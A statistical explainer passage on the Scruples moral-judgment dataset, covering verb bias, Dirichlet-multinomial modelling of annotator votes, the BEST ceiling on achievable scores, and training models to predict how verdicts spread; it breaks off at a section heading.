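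### How much the verb gives away

A model might do well on the Dilemmas by learning which words sound bad. To see how far that could go, Lourie and colleagues used a parser to find the main verb of each action in the training pairs and counted how often it belonged to the better or the worse action. They found 1,520 different verbs. A permutation test, which compares the real counts with counts after random shuffling, picked out 23 that leaned significantly one way after correction for the number of verbs tested. Some of them were:

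| Main verb | Better action | Worse action | Share worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordering | 31 | 3 | 9% |
| asking | 1,202 | 676 | 36% |
| wanting | 3,762 | 2,846 | 43% |
| telling | 1,574 | 1,912 | 55% |
| helping | 84 | 162 | 66% |
| lying | 48 | 132 | 73% |
| ruining | 18 | 92 | 84% |
| excluding | 4 | 28 | 88% |

The verb "ruining" is almost enough to predict which action people will judge worse, but it is the main verb in only 110 of roughly 47,000 actions. The significant verbs that favor one verdict by more than two to one, in either direction, together cover about 4% of actions. "Wanting" is by far the most common verb, and its verdicts split almost evenly because they depend on what the person wants. Verbs alone are therefore of limited use to a model, although a simple model that also counts the other words beats chance.

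"Helping" looks out of place among the worse actions, and "caring", "inviting" and "visiting" lean the same way. This is probably because many of the phrases describe something the writer did not do, and the main verb of "not helping my brother move" is still "helping". If so, the table measures how people judge refusals as much as how they judge the acts, and it would be misleading as a list of good and bad verbs.

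### An early attempt to predict disagreement

Wan and colleagues tried to predict from the text how much the workers would disagree. They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on the Dilemmas and four other datasets. For two of the other datasets, they could add the annotators' age, gender or ethnicity, which improved the predictions when they gave the model one annotator's details at a time. The Dilemmas don't include this information, so the model's only input was the two phrases.

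They tried two targets. One was a yes-or-no label for whether anyone had dissented. The other was the degree of disagreement, defined as one minus the majority's share of the vote (0 for a 5–0 vote, 0.2 for 4–1 and 0.4 for 3–2). On the yes-or-no label, the model predicted agreement for every pair, for an F1 of 0 and a mean squared error of 0.330. That error implies that about a third of the pairs were labeled as disagreements. It isn't clear which pairs these were, because under the paper's formula any dissent counts as disagreement, while one of its diagrams gives a threshold of three votes in five.

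On the degree of disagreement, the model had an F1 of 34.2 out of 100 and a mean squared error of 0.165. Wan and colleagues considered this the better result, but the error is too large for the labels they describe, which run from 0 to 0.4. A model that always guessed 0.2 could not have an error above 0.04. They may have rescaled the labels to run from 0 to 1, as some examples from their other datasets suggest. If so, and if the three kinds of vote were equally common, always guessing the midpoint would give an error of 0.167, so the trained model would have learned almost nothing.

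The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since current language models are far more capable than RoBERTa. Anyone repeating it would do better to predict the vote shares. Unlike a disagreement score, a forecast that 60% of workers will choose the first action as worse can be tested on which action most workers choose, as well as on how divided they are.

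## Estimating the distribution behind a handful of votes

Five votes give only a rough idea of how a population of voters would split. Suppose 80% of all workers would choose the first action in a Dilemma as the less ethical one. If five of them vote independently, the chance of exactly three votes against the first action is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205, where 10 is the number of ways to pick three voters out of five. The chance of exactly two is 0.051. A pair that divides the population 80/20 therefore produces a three-to-two vote, in one direction or the other, about 26% of the time. A pair that splits the population evenly gets a unanimous vote about 6% of the time.

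| Split among all workers | Chance of 5–0 | Chance of 4–1 | Chance of 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 77% | 20% | 2% |
| 80/20 | 33% | 42% | 26% |
| 60/40 | 9% | 34% | 58% |
| 50/50 | 6% | 31% | 63% |

The table starts from a known split and gives the chance of each vote, counting both directions. A user of Scruples knows the vote and has to estimate the split. That estimate depends on how common each kind of split is in the corpus. If nearly every pair were split 95/5, for example, most three-to-two votes would come from those lopsided pairs by chance. Lourie and colleagues estimate how common the different splits are from the votes on all the items together, using a probability model called the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution.

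### Building the model

Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of verdict $j$ in the underlying distribution of item $i$. If the voters choose independently, the vote counts follow a multinomial distribution:

$$P(Y_i \mid p_i) = \frac{N_i!}{\prod_j Y_{ij}!} \prod_j p_{ij}^{Y_{ij}}$$

The fraction counts the orders in which the votes could have arrived. With two verdicts, this is the calculation behind the table.

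The next step is a prior, a description of which underlying distributions are likely before anyone looks at the item's own votes. The Dirichlet distribution is a convenient choice, with one positive number $\alpha_j$ for each verdict:

$$P(p_i \mid \alpha) \propto \prod_j p_{ij}^{\alpha_j - 1}$$

The sum of these numbers, $A = \sum_j \alpha_j$, is the concentration. The ratio $\alpha_j / A$ is the average share of verdict $j$ across items, and $A$ controls how much individual items differ from that average. When $A$ is large, every item has nearly the same split. When $A$ is close to zero, voters are almost unanimous on most items, but the verdict they agree on varies from item to item. If every $\alpha_j$ is 1, the prior is uniform, and all possible sets of shares are equally likely.

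Nobody observes $p_i$ directly. Averaging the multinomial probability over all the values it could take, weighted by the prior, gives the probability of the counts themselves:

$$P(Y_i \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(N_i + 1)\,\Gamma(A)}{\Gamma(N_i + A)} \prod_j \frac{\Gamma(Y_{ij} + \alpha_j)}{\Gamma(Y_{ij} + 1)\,\Gamma(\alpha_j)}$$

This is the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution. The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends factorials to fractions, and for whole numbers $\Gamma(n+1) = n!$. The documentation of PyMC, a Python library for Bayesian statistics, gives the same formula, and SciPy, a general library for scientific computing, implements the distribution.

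A simpler way to get the same number is to imagine the votes arriving one at a time. The chance that the next vote goes to verdict $j$ is $\alpha_j$ plus the votes $j$ already has, divided by $A$ plus all the votes so far. For example, suppose a Dilemma has a uniform prior and gets three votes choosing action 1, then two choosing action 2. The chances are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 1/5 and 2/6, which multiply to 1/60. There are ten possible orders, so the probability of a three-to-two vote against action 1 is 1/6. The chance of a verdict rises after each vote for it because that vote is evidence about the underlying share, not because voters copy each other.

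Once the votes are in, Bayes' rule combines them with the prior. The powers of $p_{ij}$ in the two formulas add up, so the result is another Dirichlet distribution, with the counts added to the original parameters:

$$p_i \mid Y_i \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha + Y_i)$$

This is the posterior, and its mean gives the posterior shares:

$$\frac{\alpha_j + Y_{ij}}{A + N_i} = \frac{A}{A + N_i}\cdot\frac{\alpha_j}{A} + \frac{N_i}{A + N_i}\cdot q_{ij}$$

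The right-hand side is a weighted average of the corpus-wide share and the item's own vote share $q_{ij}$. The prior has the same effect as adding $A$ votes split in the corpus-wide proportions. This moves the estimate strongly toward the corpus-wide share when an item has five votes, but has a negligible effect when it has a thousand.

Lourie and colleagues list three main assumptions: votes are independent, the underlying distributions roughly follow a Dirichlet, and the number of votes on an item is unrelated to the verdicts. The third holds for the Dilemmas by design but is doubtful for the Anecdotes, since in Nguyen and colleagues' data, posts drew more comments when the forum blamed the poster. Independence is also doubtful for the Anecdotes, because commenters may have followed one another, which would make the posterior too narrow. The Dirichlet is restrictive too, because with two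 verdicts it can't describe a corpus in which most pairs are near-unanimous and a separate cluster is evenly split.

### Fitting the prior to the whole corpus

Lourie and colleagues do not choose $\alpha$ by hand. They use an empirical Bayes approach, which means that they estimate the prior from the same data, by maximum likelihood. The estimate is the value that makes the counts on all the items together most probable:

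$$\hat\alpha = \arg\max_\alpha \sum_i \ln P(Y_i \mid \alpha)$$

We can estimate the spread of the underlying distributions from items with only five votes each because each concentration implies a different mix of vote splits across the dataset. The next table shows these mixes for Dilemmas when $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2$.

| Concentration | 5–0 votes | 4–1 votes | 3–2 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 27% | 23% |
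| 2 (uniform prior) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 13% | 35% | 52% |
| very large (every pair 50/50) | 6% | 31% | 63% |

If the three kinds of vote were about equally common in the data, the fitted concentration would be near 2. An item with a single vote helps to estimate the average shares but not the concentration, which depends on how much votes on the same item agree. A thread with thousands of votes has limited influence, since all its votes reflect a single draw from the prior. The fitted averages therefore depend less on popular posts than percentages that pool all the votes do.

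No formula gives $\hat\alpha$ directly. Minka (2000), in *Estimating a Dirichlet distribution*, describes iterative methods that start from a guess and improve it. One of them repeats this update until the numbers stop changing:

$$\alpha_j \leftarrow \alpha_j \, \frac{\sum_i \sum_{m=0}^{Y_{ij}-1} \frac{1}{\alpha_j + m}}{\sum_i \sum_{m=0}^{N_i-1} \frac{1}{A + m}}$$

An inner sum is zero when there are no votes to count. The update needs only a tally, for each $m$, of how many items have more than $m$ votes for each verdict and how many have more than $m$ votes in total. *Fast MLE Computation for the Dirichlet Multinomial* (Sklar, 2014) gives a version of Newton's method, which converges faster, that needs only a single pass through the data. Either method should be quick on a corpus the size of Scruples.

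### A misprint in the published formula

Anyone who copies the likelihood from the Scruples paper will run into trouble. In the preprint and in the AAAI version, Lourie and colleagues print $\Gamma(N_i)$ where $\Gamma(N_i + 1)$ belongs, and $\Gamma(Y_{ij})$ where $\Gamma(Y_{ij} + 1)$ belongs. Since $\Gamma(n+1) = n\,\Gamma(n)$, the printed expression equals the correct probability multiplied by

$$\frac{\prod_j Y_{ij}}{N_i}$$

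This factor doesn't contain $\alpha$, so wherever the printed formula is defined, it has its maximum at the same $\hat\alpha$ as the correct one. Its values are wrong, though. With a uniform prior and five votes on a Dilemma, each of the six possible counts has a probability of 1/6, but the printed formula gives 0.200 for three to two and 0.133 for four to one. The loss, which is the negative logarithm, is then 1.61 for three to two instead of 1.79.

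The printed formula is undefined for a five-to-zero vote because it includes $\Gamma(0)$. Standard log-gamma routines return infinity at zero, which makes the loss infinite. Zero counts are not rare, since all six Anecdotes printed in the paper have at least one verdict with no votes.

A misprint in a paper may not appear in the code. *What's the BEST performance on your data?*, an online tool from the Allen Institute for AI based on the same model, returns finite scores for example inputs that include votes of four to zero and five to zero, so it must handle zeros somehow. An implementation of the full formula should return 1/6 for each of the six possible splits of five votes under a uniform prior, including the unanimous ones, which is worth checking before reusing any code. Some programmers leave out the factors that don't involve $\alpha$, in which case a three-to-two vote gives 1/60.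 The fit is still correct, but the loss values, whether from fitting $\alpha$ or training a model, can't be compared with those from the full formula.

### Two votes worked through

The two calculations below use a uniform prior for illustration. A real analysis should use the fitted prior, whose values Lourie and colleagues don't report. The difference is probably small for the Dilemmas, because a uniform prior implies a best achievable cross-entropy of 0.500, and they estimate 0.495 on the development set.

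In the library pair, all five workers voted against the request for quiet, so its raw vote share is 100%. Adding the votes to the prior gives a Dirichlet with parameters 6 and 1, whose mean is 6/7, or 0.857. The underlying share is below $x$ with probability $x^6$, which reaches 5% at $x = 0.607$. There is therefore a 95% probability that more than about 61% of workers would choose the library action, and a 26% probability that at least 20% of workers would disagree with the panel.

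The Anecdote about the cheating friend has three times as many votes. Its author says the affair is none of their business but has started to feel bad for the wife, who looks so happy. However, the author is friends with the husband, not with her. None of the 15 voters chose EVERYBODY, although anyone who condemned the silence would presumably have blamed the cheating husband too. Most of them probably answered only the question in the title, whether keeping quiet was wrong.

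The table compares the raw shares with posterior shares under two priors, each with concentration 5. One is uniform over the five verdicts. The other is centered on the overall percentages in the development set, as a rough stand-in for a fitted prior.

| Verdict | Votes | Vote share | Posterior share, uniform prior | Posterior share, centered prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTHOR | 7 | 46.7% | 40.0% | 42.5% |
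| OTHER | 8 | 53.3% | 45.0% | 53.6% |
| EVERYBODY | 0 | 0% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| NOBODY | 0 | 0% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| INFO | 0 | 0% | 5.0% | 0.5% |

The uniform prior seems a poor choice here. It puts a total of 15% on three verdicts that none of the 15 voters gave, including 5% on INFO, which receives about 2% of votes across the corpus. The centered prior gives those verdicts small, nonzero probabilities. The raw shares give them zero probability, so their cross-entropy would be infinite if a sixteenth reader voted NOBODY.

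On the narrower question of whether the author was wrong, 7 voters blamed the author and 8 did not. A uniform prior on the two classes gives a posterior mean of 47% for the share blaming the author, with a 95% interval from about 25% to 70%. The probability that most of the forum's voters would clear the author is only 60%, so the majority label, OTHER, is not much better than a coin toss as a guess about the wider population.

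### Choosing divisive items

Lourie and colleagues caption several of their printed examples "divisive", among them the affair, the tipping post and three Dilemmas with three-to-two votes. As illustrations these are harmless. Problems start when a study selects its ambiguous items in this way, because a cutoff on the raw shares also selects noise. With a uniform prior, the votes on a Dilemma have the following meanings:

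| Vote | Vote share | Posterior share | Chance that the underlying split is 60/40 or closer | Chance that it is 80/20 or more lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% | 86% | 4% | 74% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 71% | 19% | 35% |
| 3–2 | 60% | 57% | 37% | 12% |

Only 37% of the pairs with three-to-two votes would really be close to even, and about one in eight would have a majority of at least 80%. Selecting three-to-two pairs would also miss roughly 39% of the pairs that are close to even, because those would get a four-to-one or unanimous vote. If five new workers judged the three-to-two pairs, the model predicts that 48% would get another three-to-two vote and 17% would get a unanimous one. The extra votes that the makers collected on the development and test pairs would be a good test of this prediction, for anyone who can obtain them separately.

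When language models score worse on "ambiguous" Dilemmas, part of the drop may come from chance in the votes. Even a model that always picked the side most workers favor would score lower on these pairs, because on many of them the five votes happened to go the other way. Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024) reach a compatible conclusion about natural language inference in *More Labels or Cases?*, finding that neither the majority vote nor the raw vote frequencies reliably represent an item's label.

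It is better to select items by posterior probability, for example by keeping those with at least a 50% chance that the underlying split is 60/40 or closer. The affair post would pass, at 57%, but no Dilemma with five votes could. If the threshold were 80%, even an evenly split item would need about 40 votes. Someone who needs a reliable set of divisive Dilemmas will therefore have to collect more votes.

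Requiring a minimum number of votes instead would discard much of the Anecdotes data. The median is eight votes, so a threshold of nine removes at least half of the posts. Even with nine votes, the margin of error around an even split is more than 30 percentage points either way, and with fifty it is about 14. The remaining posts would also be the popular ones, so a model's score on them may not carry over to ordinary posts.

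Whether a threshold is needed depends on the score. Cross-entropy against the vote shares is an average over voters, so it is right on average even for items with few votes, and the noise largely cancels over thousands of items. The noise does not cancel in total variation distance. A perfect 50/50 forecast for an evenly divided Dilemma has an average distance of 0.19 from the shares of five votes, because five votes can't split evenly and often split more unevenly than 3 to 2.

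Posterior shares are better estimates than raw shares when few people voted. If the prior is right, they reduce the average squared error of the raw shares by a fraction $A/(A + N_i)$. With a concentration $A$ of 2, the reduction is 29% for five votes, 20% for eight and 4% for fifty. Posterior shares are useful for ranking items by how divided people are, or for describing a single item. Anyone who scores a model against them instead of the raw shares should say so, because Lourie and colleagues' published cross-entropies use the raw shares and are not comparable with scores against smoothed targets.

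## Estimating the best achievable score

A perfect score on Scruples is impossible because the votes come from a small sample of people who disagree. If workers as a whole are evenly divided on a Dilemma, even the ideal 50/50 forecast has a cross-entropy of 0.693. The majority label on such a pair is random, so any prediction of it has an expected accuracy of 50%.

### Why one person is a poor target

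Human performance, which researchers often use as the target, doesn't work for cross-entropy because one person gives a single verdict rather than a distribution. Treated as a forecast, that verdict puts 100% on one class, so the penalty is infinite if any voter disagrees. Lourie and colleagues considered pooling many people's answers into a forecast, but collecting enough of them can be prohibitively expensive. They report human scores only for F1.

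Matching a single human rater is also a low target. In a study of speaking tests for language learners, *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the same 140 items. On average, an individual rater's scores correlated at only about 0.6 with the mean of all 80. That mean was stable enough that a perfect predictor could have reached 0.99. A program that reached 0.8 would have beaten a typical rater but still been well below the best achievable score.

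Agreement between annotators also underestimates the best achievable score, although the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that it approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. When two annotators are compared, both add noise, whereas a good forecast adds none. On the Dilemmas, if every split were equally common, two random workers would agree 67% of the time, while someone who always named the more popular choice would agree with a random worker 75% of the time.

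### The oracle and BEST

Lourie and colleagues replace the human with an oracle, an imagined predictor that is given each item's underlying distribution $p_i$ but not the collected votes. The oracle is equivalent to pooling infinitely many voters. For cross-entropy, it predicts $p_i$ itself, which gives the lowest penalty on average. For accuracy and F1, it predicts the most probable verdict.

Since nobody knows $p_i$, the oracle's score has to be estimated. BEST is the oracle's expected loss $\ell$ over the posterior, which combines each item's votes with a prior fitted to the whole dataset:

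$$\text{BEST} = \mathbb{E}_{p \mid Y, \hat\alpha}\left[\ell(p, Y)\right]$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the Dirichlet parameters $\hat\alpha$ to all the vote counts.
2. For every item, draw a possible underlying distribution from its posterior, $\text{Dirichlet}(\hat\alpha + Y_i)$.
3. Score these draws against the actual votes, as if they were a model's predictions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 between 2,000 and 10,000 times and average the scores.

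This method works for almost any score. The online calculator from the Allen Institute for AI takes a list of vote counts and returns BEST for accuracy, balanced accuracy, macro F1 or soft-label cross-entropy.

According to the calculator's page, the oracle's prediction may not be optimal for every score. Macro F1, for example, is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, so INFO counts as much as OTHER. A model might score higher by predicting rare verdicts more often than the oracle does, so BEST isn't a strict limit on macro F1.

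Total variation distance, which the calculator doesn't offer, has a similar flaw. If 90% of workers would choose action 1, an honest forecast of 90% is 0.118 away from the shares of five votes on average, but a forecast of 100% is only 0.100 away. So with few votes, exaggerating can improve the score. With a uniform prior, the oracle's average distance on the Dilemmas would be about 0.14, a more sensible reference point than zero.

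### Cross-entropy without sampling

For cross-entropy, an exact formula can replace the random draws. Under a Dirichlet distribution, the expected logarithm of a share is a difference of two digamma values, where the digamma function $\psi$ is the derivative of $\ln \Gamma$. With $A$ as the concentration, item $i$ contributes

$$s_i = \sum_j \frac{Y_{ij}}{N_i}\left[\psi(A + N_i) - \psi(\alpha_j + Y_{ij})\right]$$

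and BEST is the mean of $s_i$ over the items. The corresponding expression in the Scruples paper lacks the minus sign and adds up the items instead of averaging them, so anyone who codes it as printed will get a large negative number.

With whole numbers the formula is easy to work out by hand, because $\psi(n+1) = \psi(n) + 1/n$. Take a Dilemma with the uniform prior, $\alpha = (1, 1)$, and five votes to none. Its term is $\psi(7) - \psi(6) = 1/6$, or 0.167. For four votes to one, it is

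$$0.8\left(\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{6}\right) + 0.2\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{6}\right) = 0.583$$

The same calculation gives 0.750 for a three-to-two vote. The next table compares these terms with the entropy of the observed vote shares, which is the lowest cross-entropy any prediction could get on those votes.

| Vote | Entropy of the shares | Term in BEST | Chance that the oracle picks the majority label |
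|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 0.167 | 98% |
| 4–1 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 89% |
| 3–2 | 0.673 | 0.750 | 66% |
| All three equally common | 0.391 | 0.500 | 84% |

The entropy is a hard floor because cross-entropy can be split into two parts:

$$H(q_i, \hat p_i) = -\sum_j q_{ij} \ln q_{ij} + \sum_j q_{ij} \ln \frac{q_{ij}}{\hat p_{ij}}$$

The first part is the entropy of the shares. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if the prediction equals the shares exactly. Reaching the floor would therefore require information about how these particular people voted. The oracle lacks that information, so it scores about 0.11 worse on average. In general, the gap is roughly $(K-1)/(2N)$ for $N$ votes spread over $K$ verdicts, so it shrinks as more people vote. Using the entropy of the raw shares as the target would set an impossible standard and overstate how much models could improve.

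BEST also stops being a limit if someone selects items by their votes. On the three-to-two pairs alone, the oracle's expected score is 0.750, but a model that always answered 50/50 would beat it with 0.693, because the selection guarantees that the vote was close. A study that chooses "ambiguous" Dilemmas this way can't use BEST on that subset as its target. It would need one set of votes for choosing the items and another for scoring.

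### The published values

Lourie and colleagues report these figures:

| | Anecdotes, development | Anecdotes, test | Dilemmas, development | Dilemmas, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEST, cross-entropy | 0.735 | 0.742 | 0.495 | 0.498 |
| BEST, macro F1 | 0.682 | 0.707 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Human, macro F1 | 0.468 | 0.490 | 0.807 | 0.804 |

Predicting an even split on every Dilemma scores 0.693, so a perfect reading of the text could lower the test score by only 0.195. A model that scores 0.60 has achieved a little under half of that improvement. On the Anecdotes, always predicting the corpus's overall percentages scores about 1.13, which leaves room to improve by roughly 0.4. Expressing a score as a share of the achievable improvement makes the two parts of the corpus easier to compare, and it keeps readers from mistaking a cross-entropy of 0.6 for a failure. Lourie and colleagues' best models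 scored 1.030 on the test Anecdotes and 0.566 on the test Dilemmas.

The human F1 of 0.490 on the Anecdotes is far below BEST. A reader who sincerely votes EVERYBODY or NOBODY is usually in the minority, and macro F1 weights these rare classes as heavily as the common ones. The low score mostly reflects disagreement among readers and is weak evidence of how well a person could predict the forum's votes if asked to.

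On the Dilemmas, the human score looks too high to come from a single new worker. With a uniform prior, which nearly reproduces both published BEST values, one new worker would match the majority label of five others about 71% of the time, and the majority of five new workers would match it about 78% of the time. A worker whose own vote counted toward the label would match it 80% of the time, which is almost exactly the published human score. The human predictions and the labels may share some votes, although a panel of new workers and some luck could also explain the score. Either way, a model with an F1 of 0.75 is below the "human" score in the table but probably better than one person.

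### How far to trust the estimate

To test BEST, Lourie and colleagues simulated datasets with known underlying distributions and compared its estimate with the oracle's true score. One simulation imitated the Anecdotes, with a Dirichlet prior learned from them. Another gave every item only three votes. In the last simulation, the true prior was a mixture of Dirichlet distributions, which BEST's single Dirichlet can't match. The table gives the relative errors.

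| Simulation | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Three votes per item | 1.1% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Mixture prior | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

These errors are small. An error of 1.1% would change the Anecdotes value of 0.742 by less than 0.01. But the simulated Anecdotes came from the same kind of model that BEST assumes, so the 0.1% error shows that the calculation is right, not that the model fits the Reddit votes. None of the three simulations tested what happens when voters influence one another.

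The most serious worry for the Anecdotes is that voters influence one another. If a forum were evenly divided on every post but everyone copied the first commenter, all the counts would be unanimous. The fitted concentration and BEST would both fall toward zero, because the posts would look clear-cut. But no one could know which side the first commenter would take, so the best achievable score would still be 0.693. Real copying is surely much weaker, but it also makes the counts more lopsided than the readers' opinions, so BEST comes out too low and the target is too strict. If commenters tend to contradict one another instead, BEST comes out too high.

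The evidence from this forum doesn't show how large the effect is. Goglia and colleagues took the last 100 comments before the official verdict appeared in each of 800 threads. They found no significant difference in the mix of verdicts between the first 50 and the last 50, and only 1% of users posted a new verdict afterward. Opinion within a thread seems to be stable by then, but copying would matter most among the first few comments, and a typical Anecdote has only eight votes. Copying is much less of a concern for the Dilemmas, because crowd workers answered separately.

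The assumption that the underlying distributions follow a single Dirichlet is also doubtful. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) applied a close relative of BEST to GoEmotions, a set of short texts that people labeled with emotions. A single Dirichlet couldn't describe both the near-unanimous and the divided texts. With coarse label sets, its estimate of the unavoidable error was higher than even that of an estimator chosen as the upper end of the plausible range. The paper therefore used a mixture with five or eight components, depending on the number of labels. If Scruples has the same problem, BEST is too high. The effect should be smaller in Scruples, because GoEmotions has only 3.4 annotators per text and a prior matters less with more votes. The mixture simulation also suggests that the effect is minor. A user could check whether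 a mixture fitted to part of the Anecdotes predicts the remaining counts better than a single Dirichlet does.

BEST also assumes that the number of votes on an item is unrelated to the verdicts, which is doubtful for the Anecdotes. The main concern is that posts with many votes may be more divided, which seems plausible because people like to argue. If so, they would make the fitted prior too divided for posts with few votes, and BEST would be somewhat too high. Fitting the prior separately to posts with few and many votes would show how large the effect is.

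These problems shift the estimate in different directions, so the third decimal of 0.742 is not meaningful. The Dilemmas value is more reliable. If the uniform prior were right, there would be a 95% chance that the oracle's actual score on the roughly 2,360 test pairs was within about 0.005 of BEST.

BEST may be out of reach for any program that sees only the text. Some Reddit voters read later edits or the author's replies, and these may have changed their verdicts. The oracle uses the resulting vote shares, which a model can't infer from the original post. BEST also treats misread comments and careless votes as part of the spread. That is right for scoring a model against the recorded counts, but it means 0.742 doesn't measure moral disagreement alone.

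### When a model beats BEST

The score measures how well a model predicts the community's opinions, and BEST estimates the score of an oracle given everything about those opinions except who happened to vote. A model that scores higher than BEST therefore hasn't been shown to be wiser than the community. Inoshita treats such a result as a warning with three possible causes: a wrong estimate of the limit, leaked test labels, or a mismatch in how the limit and the model were scored.

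A mismatch is the easiest to rule out. BEST has to come from the same items, classes and labels as the model's score. A study that drops INFO, merges the verdicts into two classes or leaves out posts with few votes needs a new value, and comparing its model with 0.742 would be meaningless. The votes should also come from the same source as the labels. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes an image dataset where the estimated minimum error was higher than a strong model's actual error. The people who supplied the multiple labels had seen shrunken pictures, while the original labels can be regarded as based on the full-size ones, so the estimate was for a harder task than the model's.

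If the scoring matches, leakage becomes a real possibility. The forum's threads were public, and a language model trained on them could have learned something about the actual votes. Only that information, or luck on a small sample, could take a score well below the oracle's and toward the entropy floor. On all the test Dilemmas, luck could account for about 0.005, so a score of 0.45 would need another explanation. A score above BEST doesn't rule out leakage, however, because a weak model that has memorized a tenth of the posts will score better than it otherwise would and still be far from the limit.

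### Other ceilings

Most other work on this problem estimates the Bayes error, the lowest possible rate of wrong answers. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) proposed a simple method for two classes, which is to average the probability of the less likely class over all the items. This works because the best guess on an item is wrong whenever a voter picks the less likely class.

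This method needs no prior, model or text, but it does require the true probabilities, which vote shares only roughly approximate. With five votes, the smaller share is 0, 0.2 or 0.4. If the true probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, these three values are equally common and their average gives an estimate of 20%, whereas the true value is 25%.

Ushio and colleagues proved that this bias never makes the estimate from vote shares too high on average. The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ for $m$ votes on lopsided items, but only $1/\sqrt{m}$ on evenly divided ones. On a two-class version of the image dataset, with about 50 labels per image, they showed that the bias was at most 0.003. With five votes, their general limit on the bias is 0.56, which is larger than the error rate of any sensible guess. The method therefore suits data with many labels per item better than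 it suits Scruples, where a prior can make up for some of the missing votes.

The Bayes error is the chance of missing one random person's choice, so it implies an accuracy ceiling of 75% on the Dilemmas. The accuracy version of BEST is higher, at 84%, because it is for predicting the majority label of five people, which is easier than predicting one person's choice.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extended the approach to scores that are more useful when one class is rare. They also adapted a test of such estimators for real data, where the true value is unknown. The test adds a known amount of noise to the labels and checks whether the estimate changes by the expected amount. For example, if a random 10% of Dilemma votes were reversed, a Bayes error of 25% should rise to 30%. The same kind of test would suit BEST, using the real counts instead of simulated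 ones.

Inoshita's results show that relying on any single estimate is risky. For one classifier on GoEmotions, the estimated share of its error that was unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator and the treatment of noisy annotators, so the same classifier could look far from the limit or already past it. Inoshita concluded only that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable. Scruples has more votes per item than GoEmotions, so its range should be narrower, but reporting BEST together with the entropy floor would still be good practice.

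Studies that report correlations usually use a split-half ceiling. The researcher divides the people who judged each item into two random halves, computes the shares or averages in each half, and correlates the halves across items. This correlation $r$ is too low for the full sample, which has twice as many people, so the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts it:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

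A noise-free prediction could reach a correlation of $\sqrt{r_{\text{full}}}$ with the full sample. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a comparison of how people and language models understand concepts, averaged over 1,000 such splits with about 30 raters per concept. The adjusted correlation was 0.909 for abstract words and 0.968 for concrete ones, and a separate analytical method gave values within 0.007 of these.

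A model's predictions can correlate more strongly with half of the respondents than the two halves correlate with each other, because each half has its own sampling noise and a prediction has none. The limit for predicting one half is the square root of the correlation between the halves. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the two halves had a correlation of 0.35 on differences by ideology, so the limit was $\sqrt{0.35}$, or 0.59. One model's predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with one half.

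Splitting needs a fair number of votes. *CogGym* (2026), a large comparison of people and models on psychological experiments, includes only experiments with an average of at least ten responses per item in this analysis. Most Anecdotes and all the Dilemmas have fewer. For the Dilemmas, the Dirichlet model gives the reliability without splitting. It is $N/(N + A)$ for $N$ votes and concentration $A$. With five votes and a concentration of 2, the reliability is 0.71, so even perfect forecasts would correlate with the vote shares at only about 0.85, and a study that reports 0.80 is close to that limit.

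Correlation ignores whether forecasts are too high or too confident overall, so BEST is the better target for predicted distributions. Splitting the Reddit votes in half wouldn't solve copying either. If everyone on a thread followed the first commenter, both halves would contain that commenter's opinion and agree almost perfectly. Separating shared opinion from imitation would require new votes from readers who hadn't seen the thread.

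## Training a model to predict the spread of verdicts

A neural network that classifies text usually ends in a softmax layer, which turns its raw scores into probabilities. If $z_{ij}$ is the raw score for verdict $j$ on item $i$, the prediction is

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik}}}$$

Lourie and colleagues object that this output mixes intrinsic uncertainty, which is disagreement among people, with model uncertainty, which is uncertainty in the model's prediction of how people would split. A probability of 0.5 for one action in a Dilemma could mean that half of all workers would choose it, or that all workers would choose the same action but the model can't predict which one.

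Under both readings, a single new vote is a coin toss, so a softmax can't distinguish them. They differ once several people vote on the same item. A panel of five will be unanimous about 6% of the time if workers are evenly divided, and always if they all agree.

### Replacing the softmax

The replacement, a Dirichlet-multinomial layer, keeps the raw scores and the rest of the network. An exponential makes each score positive, and the results become the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution:

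$$\hat\alpha_{ij} = e^{z_{ij}}$$

BEST fits one Dirichlet to the whole corpus, whereas this layer predicts a separate one for each item from the item's text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the Dirichlet-multinomial probability of the item's vote counts. A user supplies vote counts instead of majority labels and changes the line of code that computes the loss. Lourie and colleagues published their code, but it needs Python 3.7 and they don't intend to maintain it. Zoobot, a software package that predicts people's votes on images of galaxies, includes a version of the same loss.

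The mean of the predicted Dirichlet is each alpha divided by the sum of the alphas, which equals the softmax of the raw scores, so cross-entropy can score this model like any other. Adding a constant $c$ to every raw score leaves the softmax, and therefore the mean, unchanged, but it multiplies every alpha by $e^c$, which changes the concentration. The layer can therefore represent the concentration without additional outputs.

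### Reading the alphas

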